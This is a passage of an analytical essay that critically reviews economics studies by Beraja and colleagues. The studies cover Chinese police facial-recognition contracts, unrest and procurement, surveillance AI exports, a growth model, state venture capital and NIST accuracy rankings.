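The researchers also looked for differences in growth before the contract and found none that were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. Two years before the contract, the gap between the two groups was 0.6 products larger than in the baseline half-year, with a standard error of 0.5. Taken at face value, firms with data-rich contracts had been growing slightly more slowly beforehand, which counts against the objection. But it is also within the margin of error that they had been growing faster, by up to about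 0.14 products per half-year. If that difference had continued at the same rate after the contract, it would explain about one of the 1.9 products.

Beraja and colleagues also use a second definition of data-rich, which counts every public security contract, and compare these with contracts from other public bodies, such as schools and banks. Commercial output again rises more after the data-rich contracts. They argue that selection is unlikely to explain both results, because it often works in opposite directions under the two definitions. For example, firms with police contracts had more capital than firms with other contracts ($40 million against $13 million), but among police contractors, those in heavily surveilled prefectures had less ($13 million against $61 million).

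The footnote is inconsistent with the article's summary table, which it cites. In the table, firms with data-rich contracts have more capital on average under both definitions, with $26.4 million against $4.1 million under the first and $35.3 million against $19.9 million under the second. They are also older and have released more software under both definitions, so the table does not support the argument.

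The footnote's numbers match an older table in the working paper. That table covers only 310 firms with a first police contract, whereas the article's table covers 919, so the footnote was apparently never updated. The estimates are identical in the two versions and probably come from the larger sample, because the main regression has 17,400 observations. That is about 19 half-years of data for each of 919 firms. With 310 firms, it would be 56 half-years each, or 28 years.

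None of these tests can settle Bombardini's version of the objection, which is that police in heavily surveilled places may choose firms with better prospects. A promising firm may not have grown unusually fast yet, so its promise would not show in its earlier output. The bidding records are consistent with this, since more firms bid for data-rich contracts and their bids seem to have been lower, though the evidence on price is weak. Beraja and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that firms value the data, but a police force with more bidders can also be more selective. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-TOCRACY* (2023) that police may buy for reasons unrelated to any supplier, such as local unrest. Such reasons affect when police buy more than which firm they choose.

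#### Money, markets and tasks

The premium might exist because data-rich contracts pay more. The working paper reports a premium of 1.8 after controlling for the contract's value, but the results in that part of the table match, to three decimal places, those in another table labelled as controlling for the firm's age, capital and earlier output. One of the two labels is almost certainly wrong. The published article has a better test, which controls for a single index of the contract's value, its tasks and local GDP per person, and the result does not change.

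Heavily surveilled prefectures also tend to be richer, so their contractors may find more private customers nearby. But controlling for local GDP raises the premium to 2.6, when it should fall if local wealth explained it. Some less wealthy provinces, such as Yunnan and Guangxi, also had high camera densities, and firms there might have been catching up with the rest of the country. Bombardini therefore suggested adding a separate control for each province in each period, which would limit the comparison to contracts within the same province. The article does not report results with this control.

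Differences in the work itself may explain part of the premium, but the evidence is mixed. Controlling for how closely a contract's wording resembles that of contracts outside public security lowers the premium to 1.1, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. But adding the other controls brings it back to 1.8, and the government software that firms wrote after data-rich and data-scarce contracts had almost identical descriptions.

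#### Reputation and political ties

A contract with a well-equipped police force may improve a firm's reputation with investors and customers. To test whether this explains the premium, Beraja and colleagues looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. These firms have less reputation to gain, and their premium is still about 2.0. However, the sample is roughly half as large, and the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than four. The result gives no sign that reputation explains the premium, but it cannot rule out that explanation.

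The working paper also estimated the effect of each firm's second police contract, where reputation should matter less. That test is not usable because firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts already differed significantly beforehand, and the estimated premium for government software was 29 products, ten times the main result.

Political connections are most valuable in Beijing and Shanghai, which are also heavily surveilled. Leaving out contracts with the two cities reduces the premium by 40 per cent, to 1.1. The premium is still statistically significant, and the article describes the finding as "qualitatively unchanged", but the drop is large. These cities may offer better connections or better data, and the test cannot separate the two. Favouritism towards local firms looks less important, since the premium rises to 2.7 among firms whose first contract was outside their home province.

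#### Learning from the work

Firms' output of data management software grew by about 2.8 more programs after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones. The study uses this growth as a rough sign that firms learned from police work.

Bombardini proposed a more direct test of whether the data themselves matter. Firms that already have plenty of data, or can buy them cheaply, should gain less from police video. So should firms whose other products, such as medical AI, make little use of it. If the premium were just as large for these firms, something other than the data would have to explain it. The article splits firms by productivity, but not by how much they need the data.

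### Cameras, categories and counts

Bombardini was puzzled by the use of cameras per resident to measure how much data a contract offers. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras, and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing's contracts would count as richer in data because it has more cameras per person, although Harbin's cameras record far more people. Bombardini expected a measure that rises with both cameras and population, perhaps adjusted for the size of the inhabited area.

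Both measures are useful, since Daqing provides more images of each person and Harbin provides images of more people. The article reports much the same results when it uses total cameras instead of cameras per resident, so the choice between them does not seem to matter much.

Missing records are a bigger worry, because the prefectures in the data-scarce group had hardly any recorded camera purchases. In the working paper, average camera density is 10.6 for first contracts classed as data-rich and 0.14 for those classed as data-scarce. The stated unit, cameras per million residents, cannot be right, since the article counts 755,134 government camera purchases for 2014, or more than 500 per million people nationwide. Whatever the correct unit, the ratio is about 75 to 1.

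Places with few recorded camera purchases may have bought few cameras, or they may not have published what they bought. ChinaFile studied surveillance using the government's online procurement notices and found that some provinces post them diligently and others do not. Only 176 of its roughly 76,000 surveillance notices came from Xinjiang, even though the build-up there was known to be especially extensive at the time. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after press reports. A police contract from one of the most closely watched regions in the world could therefore count as data-scarce.

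If the gaps were random, they would blur the difference between the two groups, and the true premium would be larger than the estimate. But well-run local governments may both publish more of their purchases and be better customers, in which case some of the premium reflects good administration rather than data. Another limitation is that the median split shows whether more software follows contracts in the upper half than in the lower half, but not whether output keeps rising with the number of cameras, which would be stronger evidence that data are responsible.

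The software categories are also imperfect. The network identifies customer type with 72 per cent accuracy, so some police products could be counted as commercial, making a rise in government work look like a commercial gain. This is unlikely to explain the whole premium. The network would have to mislabel about 40 per cent of the extra government software as commercial to produce 1.9 false commercial products alongside 2.9 correctly labelled government ones. Beraja and colleagues report that it identifies government software very accurately and mainly errs by putting commercial products in the general category.

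When the researchers changed the classifier's settings or required higher confidence for its classifications, the estimated commercial premium was between 2.3 and 3.3 products, compared with 1.9 in the main estimate. The article's statement that such choices have no impact is true of the direction of the result, but not of its size.

A count of products is also a rough measure of innovation, because a simple attendance app and a platform used by a thousand shops each count as one. The result changes little when minor updates are excluded, and firms also released more video-based software, the most demanding kind, after data-rich contracts. Beraja and colleagues add that firms with more software tend to have a higher market value. That suggests the count is related to commercial success, but large firms would release more software anyway. The study has no data on the sales, profits or accuracy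 of the extra products, so it cannot show whether they were good.

### Replication

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) have published their data and code, so others can check the results independently, but no one seems to have done so yet. As of October 2026, the economics index IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite the study, and none has a title that identifies it as a replication or a comment.

Such checks often find errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on rechecks of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85 per cent of the results were fully reproducible by computer, but about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors. The inconsistencies in the Chinese study's counts, labels and percentages do not show that the main regression is wrong, but they are a good reason to rerun it with Bombardini's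 controls for each province and period and with camera density measured on a continuous scale.

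## Political unrest, police purchasing and exports

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues argue that local unrest prompts many of the Chinese police's purchases of facial recognition. They argue that the technology then dampens later unrest, and that its suppliers go on to develop more software, some of which they export. If they are right, the Chinese state has a political reason to keep giving these firms contracts, along with any data that come with them.

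The paper tests each link separately, using largely the same procurement and software records as the study of data-rich contracts.

### From unrest to purchases

The unrest figures come from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which uses software to read news reports from around the world and sort the events in them by type. The researchers took 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020 and assigned each to a prefecture and a quarter. The events are protests, demands (for a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as a threatened boycott). They then estimated this equation:

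AI_i,t+1 = β Unrest_it + α_t + γ_i + δ_t X_i + ε_it

The left-hand side is the amount of facial recognition that police in prefecture i buy in the quarter after the unrest. As in the regression for data-rich contracts, α_t removes nationwide influences and γ_i removes permanent influences, which here are those of the prefecture. X_i stands for local conditions such as GDP, population and government revenue.

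The estimate of β is about 0.20, so a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest is followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Based on the paper's summary table, that means about 18 more events are followed by about 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so a few prefectures with very many events must account for much of the variation.

The timing of purchases is consistent with police reacting to unrest. Purchases are only slightly higher before unrest, jump in the quarter after it, and then fade. Police also buy more cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hire fewer officers, and more of the new recruits work at desks. These changes suggest that police used the systems rather than buying them just to impress their superiors.

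### Can news reports measure unrest?

Automated event counts have a poor record. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) examined several automated event databases, including GDELT. In its test on Latin America, only 21 per cent of the protests in GDELT were real, according to Singer's *Study*, a news summary from Northeastern University. Software can, for example, mistake a candidate "protesting" a rival's remarks for a demonstration.

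The Chinese figures may be better or worse than that, but only about a quarter of the events they cover are protests. Another 45 per cent are threats, and the rest are demands. The totals are also inconsistent. The summary table reports an average of 2.4 events across 8,167 prefecture-quarters, which implies nearly 20,000 events, more than twice the 9,267 given in the text. Either the table counts some events more than once or the two figures cover different sets of events.

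Random errors would make the link between unrest and purchases look weaker than it is. Uneven news coverage is a more serious problem because it could make a link appear where none exists. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) warn that changes in coverage can bias GDELT's counts, so they divide protests by all other events in the same country and year. Three of the four researchers also wrote *AI-tocracy*, which uses event counts without this correction. The term α_t accounts for nationwide changes in coverage, but not for a fast-growing city that attracts more reporters and also buys more police technology.

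Cantoni and colleagues also replaced GDELT's figures from February 2014 to February 2015 with interpolated ones, because GDELT was changing its methods at the time. That period covers most of the first year of data in *AI-tocracy*.

Beraja and colleagues are mainly concerned with censorship. They report that their counts are close to those of Radio Free Asia, and that protests, demands and threats each give similar results even though censors probably treat them differently. These checks are a reasonable response to concerns about censorship, but they don't rule out uneven coverage, which could affect all three types of event in the same way.

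### Weather as an instrumental variable

Even with a perfect count, something else, such as rapid growth, could cause both unrest and police spending. The researchers therefore use weather as an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that affects purchases only through its effect on unrest. Suppose people in two similar cities are ready to protest, but a thunderstorm keeps those in one city at home. If police in the other city then buy more facial recognition, local politics are unlikely to explain the difference.

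The researchers began with 18 weather measures and their combinations. They also recorded whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day, since rain can only stop a protest that people were planning. They then selected among these variables using LASSO, a statistical method that keeps the most useful predictors and drops the others. The top predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere.

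With this instrument, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases is 0.35 to 0.38, nearly double the ordinary estimate. But the method divides the data at random, and the published figures come from a single division. When the researchers tried 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the ordinary one.

Many studies use weather as an instrument to isolate the effect of one variable on an outcome. Each is evidence that weather affects that variable, which might in turn affect the outcomes of other studies that use weather. This would violate their assumption that weather affects the outcome only through the variable they are studying. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations, and found that plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results.

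Thunder is an example of this problem. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* notes that economists have used lightning as an instrument for telephone coverage, including landlines in China. A storm might therefore change how people organise or how news gets out. It might also damage cameras that police then replace.

Beraja and colleagues partly address the concern that storms might lead directly to purchases. If they did, weather by itself should predict purchases, but LASSO selected no weather measure as a predictor. However, weather by itself does not strongly predict unrest either. The instrument depends heavily on information about unrest elsewhere, which is political rather than natural. The weather results agree with the simpler regression, but they are weaker independent support than they first appear, and the timing of the purchases is at least as persuasive.

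### Do the purchases reduce unrest?

Comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the paper's admission that the researchers "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest. They instead ask whether weather that usually goes with unrest has a smaller effect where police have already accumulated more facial recognition:

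Unrest_it = β1 Stock_i,t−1 + β2 Weather_it + β3 (Weather_it × Stock_i,t−1) + α_t + γ_i + δ_t X_i + ε_it

*Stock* is the facial recognition technology that police had bought by the end of the previous quarter. *Weather* is the unrest that the LASSO model predicts for that prefecture and quarter. The coefficient β3 is negative if police AI dampens the effect of unrest-prone weather.

In the main estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather conducive to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock of police AI is average, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where the stock is one standard deviation above average. The researchers then replaced police AI in the estimate with other factors that might explain the pattern.

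| Combined with unrest-prone weather | Change in the weather's effect (β3) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Police AI and cameras together | −0.57 | 0.23 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01 | 0.02 |

AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals serves as a placebo test, in which the effect should be absent. If police AI were only a sign of capable local government, AI bought by other public bodies should show the same pattern. Its estimated effect is much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports the paper's interpretation, but the support is limited because the estimate for police AI is imprecise. The difference between the two estimates is about 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.12 if they are independent, so it could be due to chance.

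The result also applies mainly to bad quarters. In average weather, a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI is associated with a fall in unrest of less than 0.01 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events a quarter. Police who buy facial recognition may also tighten control in other ways. Adjusting for earlier police hiring leaves the result almost unchanged, but hiring is only one of those ways. GDELT counts only events that reach the news, so the fall in unrest could partly reflect less reporting.

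Beraja told MIT News that the finding "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

The first two links are also in some tension. If unrest causes purchases and purchases reduce unrest, each round of buying should weaken the reason for the next. For the cycle to perpetuate itself, as the paper describes, police would have to keep buying in quiet times or suppliers would have to find other customers.

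### What the suppliers gained

To study the suppliers, Beraja and colleagues call a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing. They follow firms before and after their first such contract.

Two years after the contract, firms had released about 10 more software products than the model would predict without it, a reported rise of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were commercial and three or four were for government. The firms had not been growing noticeably faster before the contract.

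The figure of 10 products is much larger than the gain of about two commercial products from data-rich contracts, but it reflects all the effects of a police contract, while the smaller estimate covers only the benefit of extra data.

A closer comparison is between police suppliers and firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies, also in places with recent unrest. The table shows how many additional products police suppliers had released after two years, with standard errors in brackets.

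| Method | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Observed unrest | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Observed unrest, controlling for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Unrest predicted from weather | 7.5 (1.9) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Unrest predicted from weather, with the same controls | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) |

Controlling for firm size and contract value reduces the commercial gain by more than half in both versions. In the version with observed unrest, the remaining gain is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues argue that controlling for contract value overcorrects, because a large payment is one of the ways a contract helps a firm innovate.

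Payment belongs in the estimate if the question is whether repression can finance innovation, but a study of government data needs to remove it. The control combines contract value and firm size in one index, so it can't show how much of the drop in the estimated effect is due to money. The remaining effect may come from data, but also from reputation or the kind of work police ask for. The paper therefore provides better evidence that police purchases can fund new software than that police data produce it.

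Firms also released more programs for storing and managing data, as they did after data-rich contracts. However, a firm would need such programs to run a large system even if it never trained an algorithm on the footage.

Political motives do not seem to have pushed firms into narrower work. Police contracts that followed unrest led to at least as much commercial software as those awarded in calmer periods. Unrest is therefore not essential to the commercial gain, and ordinary police demand may produce much the same effect.

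Beraja and colleagues describe the firms' new products as mostly small inventions. They also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its AI innovation mainly to repression.

### Firms without contracts

A contractor may take engineers and customers from other firms, but it may also help those firms, for instance when its employees join them and bring their knowledge. Economists call these effects spillovers, and the paper looks for them in three groups of facial recognition firms that never won a government contract.

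| Firms without contracts | Change in all software after two years | Change in commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Based where unrest occurred | +24.0 (10.1) | +9.8 (4.7) |
| Based in the same prefecture as a firm that won a politically motivated contract | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Owned by the same parent as such a firm | −0.5 (0.4) | +1.4 (0.3) |

Beraja and colleagues find no evidence of harm and some signs of benefit. Their clearest result is an estimated effect of zero on firms based near a contract winner, which is evidence against large local losses.

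A spillover is an unlikely explanation for the result in places with unrest. Firms that won no contracts released 24 more products, more than twice the increase among firms that did win them. More likely, unrest, or news coverage of it, is more common where AI firms are growing quickly anyway. That would also be a concern for the main results, but a limited one, because contractors are often based in a different place from the police force that hires them.

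Among firms with the same parent, commercial software rose while total software fell slightly, so software with no clearly identified customer must have fallen. Some of the commercial gain may reflect a shift between types of product, or how the researchers' software classified the products.

These tests also cover only facial recognition firms. The paper acknowledges that the industry may have drawn talent and capital away from other kinds of AI or from fields outside AI. No one can calculate the national gain from these figures without knowing how much, if anything, those areas lost.

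### Exports by police suppliers

Beraja and colleagues also examined exports, but found only 176 export deals among all the facial recognition firms in their data. Firms whose first contract was a politically motivated police contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts from places with similar levels of unrest. The researchers describe this as a tripling of the likelihood.

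The proportion is impressive partly because exporting was so rare. Only 1 per cent of firms with a politically motivated police contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. An increase of more than 3 percentage points is possible in this group only because the regression gives more weight to firms with more subsidiaries. The result therefore depends heavily on a few large corporate groups, which may have had the staff and contacts to sell abroad anyway.

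### Who buys from China and from the United States

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on AI export deals by firms from every exporting country. They started with the bibliography of a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for further deals by those firms and by other firms listed in a financial database. Software extracted the details, and research assistants checked them.

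The result is 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, including 250 by Chinese firms and 215 by American firms. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57. The paper calls this "roughly twice as many", but it is closer to one and a half times. The phrase better fits an earlier count in Beraja's 2022 slides, *Data, AI, and the State*, which gave 84 countries for China and 43 for the United States. The American figure has since risen by a third while the Chinese one has barely changed, so the size of China's lead depends on how thoroughly researchers search for deals.

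The difference in which countries buy is clearer than the difference in total exports. The paper divides importing countries by their Polity score, a standard rating of political institutions, and treats those below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies.

| Exporter | Average deals per mature democracy | Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
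| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. Beraja and colleagues therefore control for income and distance, and compare sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technology, such as robotics. On this measure, autocracies and weak democracies are 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The difference is close to zero for American exports. China's other advanced exports do not follow this pattern.

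Some American firms may avoid selling to autocracies or keep quiet about the sales. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced restrictions on sales, the first in 2018. Before then, American sales already leaned strongly towards mature democracies and the Chinese pattern was present, although somewhat weaker, so company bans do not explain the contrast. Unreported deals are harder to rule out. American firms publicise some sales to autocracies, including one to Kuwait, but nobody knows how many they leave out.

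Countries that received more Chinese aid were not more likely to buy, so aid does not explain the pattern either. Unrest may explain part of it. An autocracy or weak democracy is 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when its unrest is one standard deviation higher. The researchers find no such response in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. The response to unrest resembles that of Chinese police forces, but the unrest figures again come from GDELT and have the same weaknesses.

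Foreign governments may be buying surveillance AI to stay in power, but the evidence that it keeps them there is weak. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. A difference of four countries could easily have other causes. Elections also became less fair where governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. Beraja and colleagues treat the purchases and the decline in institutions as two results of the same move towards tighter control.

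### Exports and technical leadership

Both papers connect these sales to China's strength in AI. *AI-tocracy* treats exporting as a sign that a firm has reached the technological frontier, a common assumption in research on trade. That assumption is doubtful here because a government that orders a city surveillance system is also buying cameras, installation and maintenance, and may choose a supplier for its price or because it asks few questions. Beraja and colleagues also mention possible state subsidies and features suited to political control, but they can't test either with their data.

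The deal counts are a poor measure of quality. The researchers know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, and surveillance AI has no customs code of its own. They therefore compare AI deals from press releases and news reports with other technology that customs officials record. If Chinese firms announce a larger share of their sales than their competitors do, China's lead will look bigger than it is.

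Accuracy tests are better evidence of technical leadership. Beraja and colleagues cite a ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which Chinese firms held the top four places for facial recognition. It supports the claim that China had some of the world's best facial recognition developers, but can't show whether police contracts made them so good.

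## From company gains to a national industry

A police contract can make one firm more productive without making the country's AI industry any larger. The Chinese studies compare firms with each other, so they can miss a loss that is spread thinly across everyone else.

A rough calculation shows that loss could be small and still cancel the contractors' gain. The data study lists 7,837 facial recognition firms, and its main regression covers about 919 that won a first police contract. If half of those contracts were data-rich and each led to 1.9 extra commercial products, the total gain was about 870 products over three years. The other 6,900 or so firms would cancel that gain if they released an average of 0.13 fewer products each. The main estimate has a standard error of about half a product, so a regression of similar precision would not detect a loss that small. The method also removes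 any effect shared by all firms in the same half-year, which would include a general loss of customers to contractors.

### How other firms can lose

Suppose a chain of shopping centres plans to buy a shopper-tracking system from a firm that has never worked for the police. A police contractor then offers a slightly more accurate system and wins the sale. The contractor registers a new commercial product, and its rival may abandon its own. The country gains only the difference in quality between the two systems, but the study counts a whole extra product. The national gain is larger if the contractor takes the customer from a foreign supplier, or sells to someone who would otherwise have bought nothing.

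Contracts may also discourage new firms. A start-up without police footage has to buy or collect its training images, and investors may not fund it if they expect contractors to win the market. This loss is hard to measure because registration records don't include companies that were never founded. Contracts could also encourage new firms, since the chance of winning one may attract founders.

Surveillance companies also compete with other industries for engineers. China can't quickly train more engineers who can build neural networks, so if police contracts pay well, surveillance companies can outbid makers of medical or translation software for them. The spillover tests in *AI-tocracy* left out firms in other fields, which are the ones that would lose engineers.

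### A model of the whole economy

To find out whether company gains can add up to gains for a national industry, economists need a model in which firms compete, enter the market and use up resources. Beraja and colleagues built one for the February 2021 version of the data study, though they do not mention it in the abstract of a later version. In this directed technical change model, firms choose what kind of product to invent, and government policy can change which kind is most profitable.

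The model economy has government software, commercial software, and other products that need no data. The state taxes households and uses the money to buy government software, which produces surveillance. Surveillance generates government data as a by-product, and private transactions generate private data. Any firm can buy private data, but only government contractors can use government data. The quality of a commercial software product is:

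qc = [α × dg^((γ−1)/γ) + (1−α) × dp^((γ−1)/γ)]^(βγ/(γ−1)) × xc^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dg, dp | Government data and private data that the firm uses |
| xc | Other inputs, such as hardware and electricity |
| α | How productive government data are compared with private data |
| γ | How easily one kind of data replaces the other; it is above 1, so a firm can manage without government data |
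| β | How much data matter compared with other inputs |

An innovator can pay a fixed cost to compete for a government contract, with a set chance of winning. A winner must make government software and receives a fixed amount of data that it can reuse in a commercial product. Everyone else can still make commercial software from private data. Innovators keep entering until the expected profit from one more product just covers the cost of inventing it.

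Suppose the state gives each contractor more data. Contractors earn more because the same data improve both their government and their commercial software. Higher profits attract more innovators, the economy puts more resources into research, and the long-run growth rate rises. In the model, spending more on surveillance also raises long-run growth, because it generates more data.

Extra data also steer innovation towards software, as long as buyers readily switch to software when it gets cheaper. The model measures this readiness by ε, the percentage rise in software purchases relative to other products when software becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to them. Innovation shifts towards software if:

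ε ≥ [χ + β(χ−1)] / [1 + β(χ−1)]

Here χ measures how strongly demand for a single product responds to its own price. If, for illustration, χ = 3 and β = 0.5, then ε must be at least 2.

#### Growth, consumption and privacy

Faster growth does not necessarily make people better off. Resources that go into inventing and producing software are not available for consumption, and people may dislike having the state collect and share their data. The model includes both costs in its formula for a household's long-run welfare:

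U = 1/[ρ − (1−θ)η] × (C/Y − φ × Dg/Y)^(1−θ) × 1/(1−θ)

The growth rate is η, and C/Y is the share of output that households consume. Dg/Y is the ratio of government data to output, and φ is the amount of consumption a household would give up to avoid one more unit of that data. The household's impatience is ρ, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the household. More government data raises η, but it lowers C/Y and increases the privacy cost.

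In a numerical example, Beraja and colleagues set α at 0.8 to match their estimates for Chinese firms. At that value, a government that wants to maximise welfare should provide some data if people do not mind the data collection. If α is below 0.7, it should provide none, because firms gain too little from reusing the data. Even when α is 0.8, it should provide none if there is a modest-looking privacy cost (φ = 0.1).

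In a related example, growth rises from 2 to 6 per cent as surveillance spending rises from nothing to a third of the economy. But households are best off when the share is about a tenth, and their welfare is about 40 per cent lower at a third, even when surveillance does them no direct harm. A government that cares more about control than welfare could therefore overspend on surveillance and still point to faster growth.

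The paper describes these figures as speculative because several of the numbers behind them lack good estimates. Even α, which is supposed to come from the Chinese evidence, is uncertain. The paper derives it from a "relative elasticity" of about two-thirds between commercial and government software. That looks like the ratio of two extra commercial products to three extra government ones, whereas an elasticity normally compares percentage changes. The published study's percentages, 20.2 and 51.9, give a ratio of about 0.4. A lower ratio points to weaker economies of scope, and a fairly small drop in α would make providing no data the best policy.

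#### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's assumptions make a national gain more likely by excluding or weakening most of the ways other firms could lose. The model assumes that government work doesn't take resources away from a firm's commercial production. Research uses up goods rather than researchers' time, so surveillance companies can't exhaust the supply of engineers. An inventor keeps a monopoly on each product forever, and no new product makes an old one obsolete.

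The model's assumption that contractors do not share government data with other firms has the opposite effect. Nothing about the data prevents sharing, and according to the paper, giving it to all firms would encourage still more innovation.

The model also leaves out foreign countries, so it can't show whether Chinese firms would beat American or Japanese ones. It uses one representative household for the whole population, so if the police watch a minority far more closely than everyone else, the model averages that group's loss with the majority's gain. The model shows that company gains can raise national growth under certain conditions, but not that they did so in China.

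### State capital as a rival explanation

The Chinese state also invests in AI firms, which could explain much of the industry's growth without any role for data. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the investments of 1,863 government venture capital funds. Like private venture capitalists, these funds buy shares in young companies, but their money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. Most of it passes through other funds first, so the paper follows it through up to four layers of ownership.

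Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. That equals about 33 years of total government purchases of AI, which the paper puts at $5.6 billion a year. Not all of this money went to what most people would call AI, because the researchers identified AI firms by searching company registrations for terms that included "big data" and "automation". Fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 1.4 million firms that matched received any of the money, although SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on the paper, describes it as going to all of them.

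#### Where the money went

Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly. Poorer provinces' share of government funds is larger than their share of the country's AI firms. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds partly make up for missing private investors, because many founders can't easily move to Beijing or Shanghai. In the poorer provinces, a larger share of government investment comes from funds run by a firm's own local government.

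Government funds also chose firms with weaker records. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, government-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500 per cent, a higher rate than privately backed firms, but it is easier to grow quickly from a low base. For example, a government-backed firm that went from two products to 12 would grow by 500 per cent. A privately backed firm that went from six to 30 would grow by 400 per cent but add more than twice as many products. In the actual data, privately backed firms also had the higher total output.

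About 71 per cent of the firms that received both government and private funding received the government money first. The paper suggests that private investors treat a government investment as a sign that a firm is promising or fits future policy. In support of this, private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money arrived through another fund. The link was also stronger for firms that had produced little software, since investors had less evidence to judge them by.

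But the order of investment does not show that government money caused the private investment, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage. The 71 per cent also leaves out firms that never attracted private money. Of the 9,623 government-backed AI firms, 4,115 received both kinds of investment, and the other 57 per cent have no recorded private investment. The paper says more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost, and warns of corruption and political capture.

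#### Can capital explain the data premium?

State capital is a good explanation for the industry's general growth, including some of the growth that followed police contracts of every kind. It could explain the extra growth after data-rich contracts only if state investors put more money into firms with those contracts than into similar firms with data-scarce ones.

They may have done so. A contract with a well-equipped police force could attract a government fund, and the fund could then attract private investors. Beraja and colleagues report that controlling for a firm's external financing before the contract does not affect their results, but this leaves out money that arrived afterwards. Heavily surveilled prefectures tend to be richer, while local government funds matter most in poorer places. This is only a weak reason for doubt, because contractors are often headquartered somewhere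 other than where the police force that hires them is based.

Both studies identify firms through the Tianyancha company database, so researchers could link their records and check whether investment rose more after data-rich contracts and whether the premium remains among firms that received no state capital. Until then, data and capital are best treated as possible complements, since a firm with police footage still needs money to train on it.

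### Chinese firms in the NIST tests

Tests by NIST, the US standards agency, show how China's facial recognition compared with the rest of the world's. NIST accepts algorithms from developers anywhere and runs them on images the developers cannot see. It tests verification and identification separately.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported on 127 identification algorithms. In searches of 1.6 million people, the best algorithm of 2018 missed one-twentieth as many matches as the best of 2013. They attribute the improvement to deep neural networks, which had spread so widely that at least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best of 2013.

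Chinese entries did best in the strictest test, which allowed a false match in only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database. In a database of 12 million people, an algorithm from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, missed 10.7 per cent of the people it should have found. Yitu missed 12.4 per cent and Microsoft 15.8 per cent. Microsoft did best when the algorithm only had to rank candidates for a human reviewer.

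The Chinese lead in verification then widened. In June 2018, Yitu ranked first, the Shenzhen institute second, two Russian companies third and fourth, and Megvii fifth (Biometric Update, *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*). By August 2020, seven of the top ten entries were Chinese (Biometric Update, *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). In identification, SenseTime and CloudWalk held the top two places in April 2022 (Biometric Update, *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*).

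After that, the lead became less clear. In early 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in the test with 12 million mugshots, while CloudWalk, SenseTime and Japan's NEC led other categories, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Megvii still shared first place in verification in March 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024). That October, a start-up from Kazakhstan came first in four verification categories, but Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing* still listed CloudWalk, Megvii and SenseTime among the most accurate developers.

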